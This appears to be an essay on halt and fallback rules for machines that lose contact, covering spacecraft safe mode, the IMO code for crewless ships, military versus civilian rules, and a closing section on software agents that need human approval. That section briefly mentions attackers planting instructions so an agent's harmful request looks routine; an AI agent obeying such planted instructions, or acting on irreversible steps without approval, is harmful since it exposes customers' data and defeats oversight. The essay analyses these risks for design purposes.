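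If the European Space Agency's Solar Orbiter is in safe mode and cannot find Earth, it keeps its heat shield towards the Sun, rolls around one axis and transmits a special tone, according to the website Copernical. It has to roll because its backup antenna moves up and down but not sideways. When the signal sweeps across Earth, a ground station picks it up and engineers can begin the recovery. This safe state needs working power, thrusters or wheels to control direction, and a radio, so a factory-style power cut would be disastrous.

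Halting can do harm even in space, as the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo recently showed. On 21 November 2026 it fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a software glitch cut short the 37-minute burn, which achieved about 77% of the planned change in velocity. When controllers regained the signal after a scheduled loss of contact, they found the probe in safe mode. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) reports that it is in a 75-hour orbit instead of the planned 58-hour one. ESA adapted the remaining manoeuvres without adding any burns, and still expected the mission's two orbiters to separate on 9–10 December.

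Controllers could not have corrected the burn in time. *Spacecraft bound for Mercury begins 'tricky' arrival* reports that, before a September manoeuvre about 200 million km from Earth, an ESA manager put the delay between a check and the resulting command at about 30 minutes. With that delay, a correction for a fault ten minutes into the burn would arrive three minutes after the burn was due to end.

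Stopping is riskier for a probe braking into orbit than for a telescope, because the telescope can resume observing later but the probe may fly past its planet. Safe mode was only one part of ESA's plan for BepiColombo's orbit insertion, which was designed to tolerate interruptions and other unexpected events. The spacecraft arrived more slowly than planetary probes usually do, which probably helped, and its controllers had spent five months rehearsing the arrival with deliberately introduced problems.

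Safe mode can also protect a spacecraft from its operators' mistakes. On 15 January 2026, NASA's planet-hunting telescope TESS turned towards a target with its solar panels at the wrong angle to the Sun. According to NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026), the batteries slowly drained until the low power triggered safe mode, and observations resumed three days later. *NASA confirms TESS temporarily felled by command error*, a news summary by Briefly, attributes the problem to a command from the ground that no guardrail blocked. Human approval would not have helped, because people had sent the command.

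The protection system can also fail. In November 2026, Starfish Space lost contact with its first Otter spacecraft because of a glitch in the fault protection system. The loss ended a $15 million NASA mission to inspect dead satellites (Boyle, 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*). In a factory, somebody could have walked over and reset the machine, but according to Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, Starfish, NASA and their partner Astro Digital concluded that they could not recover the spacecraft.

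Halting a spacecraft, like halting a factory robot, usually causes little disruption and endangers nobody, so the factory practice of waiting for a person to approve a restart carries over well. But a factory watchdog would put a probe into safe mode during every scheduled break in contact. Spacecraft need halt triggers based mainly on faults they can detect in themselves, such as a low battery.

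### Crewless ships

A crewless cargo ship may also be far from help, but it shares the sea with other vessels. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version is expected to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. In December 2026 a committee is due to start planning how countries will gather experience with the voluntary code.

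The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Each ship should have an "operational envelope", a description of what it can do safely and under what conditions. One failed system need not trigger a halt if the ship as a whole stays within the envelope. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a testable "fallback state" that its designers defined in advance. This response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment.

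Several provisions deal with poor or lost communication:

- The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure.
- Operators should monitor the link against stated requirements, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary.
- If a security incident cuts communication, the ship should enter a fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure control returns.
- Engines and electrical systems should tolerate the loss of the link.
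- The ship should be able to anchor automatically or by remote control in a fallback state.

The code does not specify whether a ship that loses contact should stop, anchor, hold its position or sail on. Suppose a ship loses its link in deep water, 5 nautical miles upwind of rocks. If it stops its engines and drifts at 2 knots, it reaches the rocks in two and a half hours. A tug 30 nautical miles away, travelling at 10 knots, needs three hours to reach the ship's starting point. Holding position under power would be safer, but in a busy shipping lane it could leave the ship in the path of other ships. The code allows for such differences by calling for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment requires it.

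Other crews also need to know what the ship will do. Under the international collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night, and most other vessels must keep out of its way. A ship that has lost its link but can still steer would probably not qualify for this right of way, and the code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. The ship therefore has to keep avoiding collisions without supervision. The code's provision on announcing a fallback state mentions the ship's own crew and remote operators but not nearby vessels, and the remote operators may not get the message if the link is down.

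The code also says that the navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the ship's master, who may be ashore, has approved it. If a storm moves across the route after the link fails, nobody can approve a detour. The master could approve alternative routes before departure, or the designers could make sheltering from storms one of the fallback states. The code expects remote operators to be "always" able to take over from autonomous functions, which is impossible without a link.

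If a crewless ship stopped whenever it lost its communication link, pirates could stop it by jamming the link. The code requires only an "appropriate" fallback state after a security incident, so a designer could choose one that keeps the ship moving. Crewless ships need a fallback state they can reach, as aircraft do, and must account for surrounding traffic, as cars do. In some waters they also face adversaries, as weapons do. A rule copied from only one of these settings would miss the problems found in the others.

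### The case for borrowing

Engineers who borrow from other industries can avoid repeating those industries' mistakes. Radio signals fail for the same physical reasons in civilian and military machines, and serious accidents are often too rare for one industry to learn quickly from its own. IMO's code already draws on shared methods for risk assessment. It refers to IEC 61508, the general standard behind the failure limits of the factory protocol PROFIsafe, and to STPA, a technique for finding unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts.

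Armed forces have long experience of working with poor communication links. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) describes scout robots that have to work underground with limited communication and no GPS. Companies that inspect sewers or mines face the same difficulties and could learn from how soldiers plan for them. Civilian regulators and engineers have more experience of certification, including numerical failure limits and independent assessment. An army could use these methods to check a weapon's halt rule without adopting a civilian rule.

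Arkin and Sukhatme also credit contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with major advances in self-driving cars. This is good evidence that technology moves from military to civilian use. It is weaker evidence that halt rules do, because the contest cars drove on closed courses, where a stopped car did not delay an ambulance.

### The case against

An engineer who wants to borrow a military rule may not be able to find out how well it worked. Firlej and Taeihagh note that some military rules, such as rules of engagement, are classified. In 2026 the Pentagon removed its public weapons-testing reports, which made independent checks even harder. A supplier can advertise a halt rule as proven in combat without showing customers how often it failed.

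Armies and civilian operators also accept very different losses. Suppose a lost-link procedure destroys one aircraft in every ten that lose contact. An army might accept this for cheap drones if the alternative were sending soldiers. If a delivery company used the same procedure for 10,000 flights a day and 1% of them lost contact, it would have ten crashes a day. Civilian procedures can also fail in military use, since they require operators to share their lost-link routes, which armed forces have to hide.

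The law on human control reflects different aims in war and on the roads. Firlej and Taeihagh compare the positions of two US government departments. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons required human judgement over the use of force, while the Transportation Department's 2018 guidance no longer assumed that a vehicle needed a human driver. People in the military debate feared losing control over life-and-death decisions, but many in transport hoped that removing the driver would bring benefits. A rule that keeps a person involved may therefore count as a safeguard in one department and an unnecessary restriction in the other.

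The law of armed conflict also allows an attack that is expected to harm some civilians, if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Product safety law gives carmakers no comparable permission. The legal standard for approving military targets therefore can't be used to decide what risks a robotaxi may impose on pedestrians.

### Methods, rules and numbers

These objections apply much more to finished rules than to the methods for writing and testing them. A robot, an aircraft or a ship can be required to reach a safe state within d seconds once its link has been down for t seconds. Engineers in any setting can also inject faults, measure how link losses cluster, and compare the harm of acting with the harm of waiting. These methods carry over because engineers must supply facts about the new setting to use them.

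A rule carries over to a new setting only if the conditions that justify it also hold there. Requiring a person to restart a halted machine suits factory robots and most spacecraft, because they can wait safely. Under the same rule, a driverless car that halted in a live traffic lane would stay there longer.

Numbers, such as timeouts, carry over least well. In the draft manual, the delivery drone waits 225 times as long as the casting robot before it treats silence as a failure, and neither wait would suit the other machine.

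Measured failure rates also depend on the setting, because the mix of link losses differs. Suppose a halt rule fails in 0.1% of complete losses and 20% of one-way losses. It would fail in about 0.12% of all losses where one in 1,000 is one-way, but in about 2.1% where one in ten is.

Figures that describe people or physics carry over more easily. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second in the factory distance formula would also be reasonable in a warehouse, but it would be too low for a playground, where children run.

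### Software agents that ask before acting

The same six conditions apply to software agents that need approval to spend money, send data or delete files. Doing nothing is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave records missing or duplicated. Waiting usually does little harm, unless the agent is repairing a hospital's booking system. Agents often get no response from their approvers, and these gaps are far from independent, because every agent in an office may lose its approvers when staff go home at six o'clock.

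An attacker often gains more from getting a harmful request approved than from blocking an approval, and may plant instructions that make the request look routine. The approver may be available but poorly informed. Firlej and Taeihagh quote American diplomats describing the same problem with weapons, where an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little if any judgement. The people at risk may be customers who never see the agent's request to send their data.

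An agent should not treat silence as approval for most actions that are hard to undo, and a permission gate can enforce this rule. The agent also needs a safe way to pause, such as keeping the old database until the new copy is complete. Developers have to base how long an approval lasts on the agent's task, because a payment that was correct on Friday evening may be a duplicate by Monday morning.
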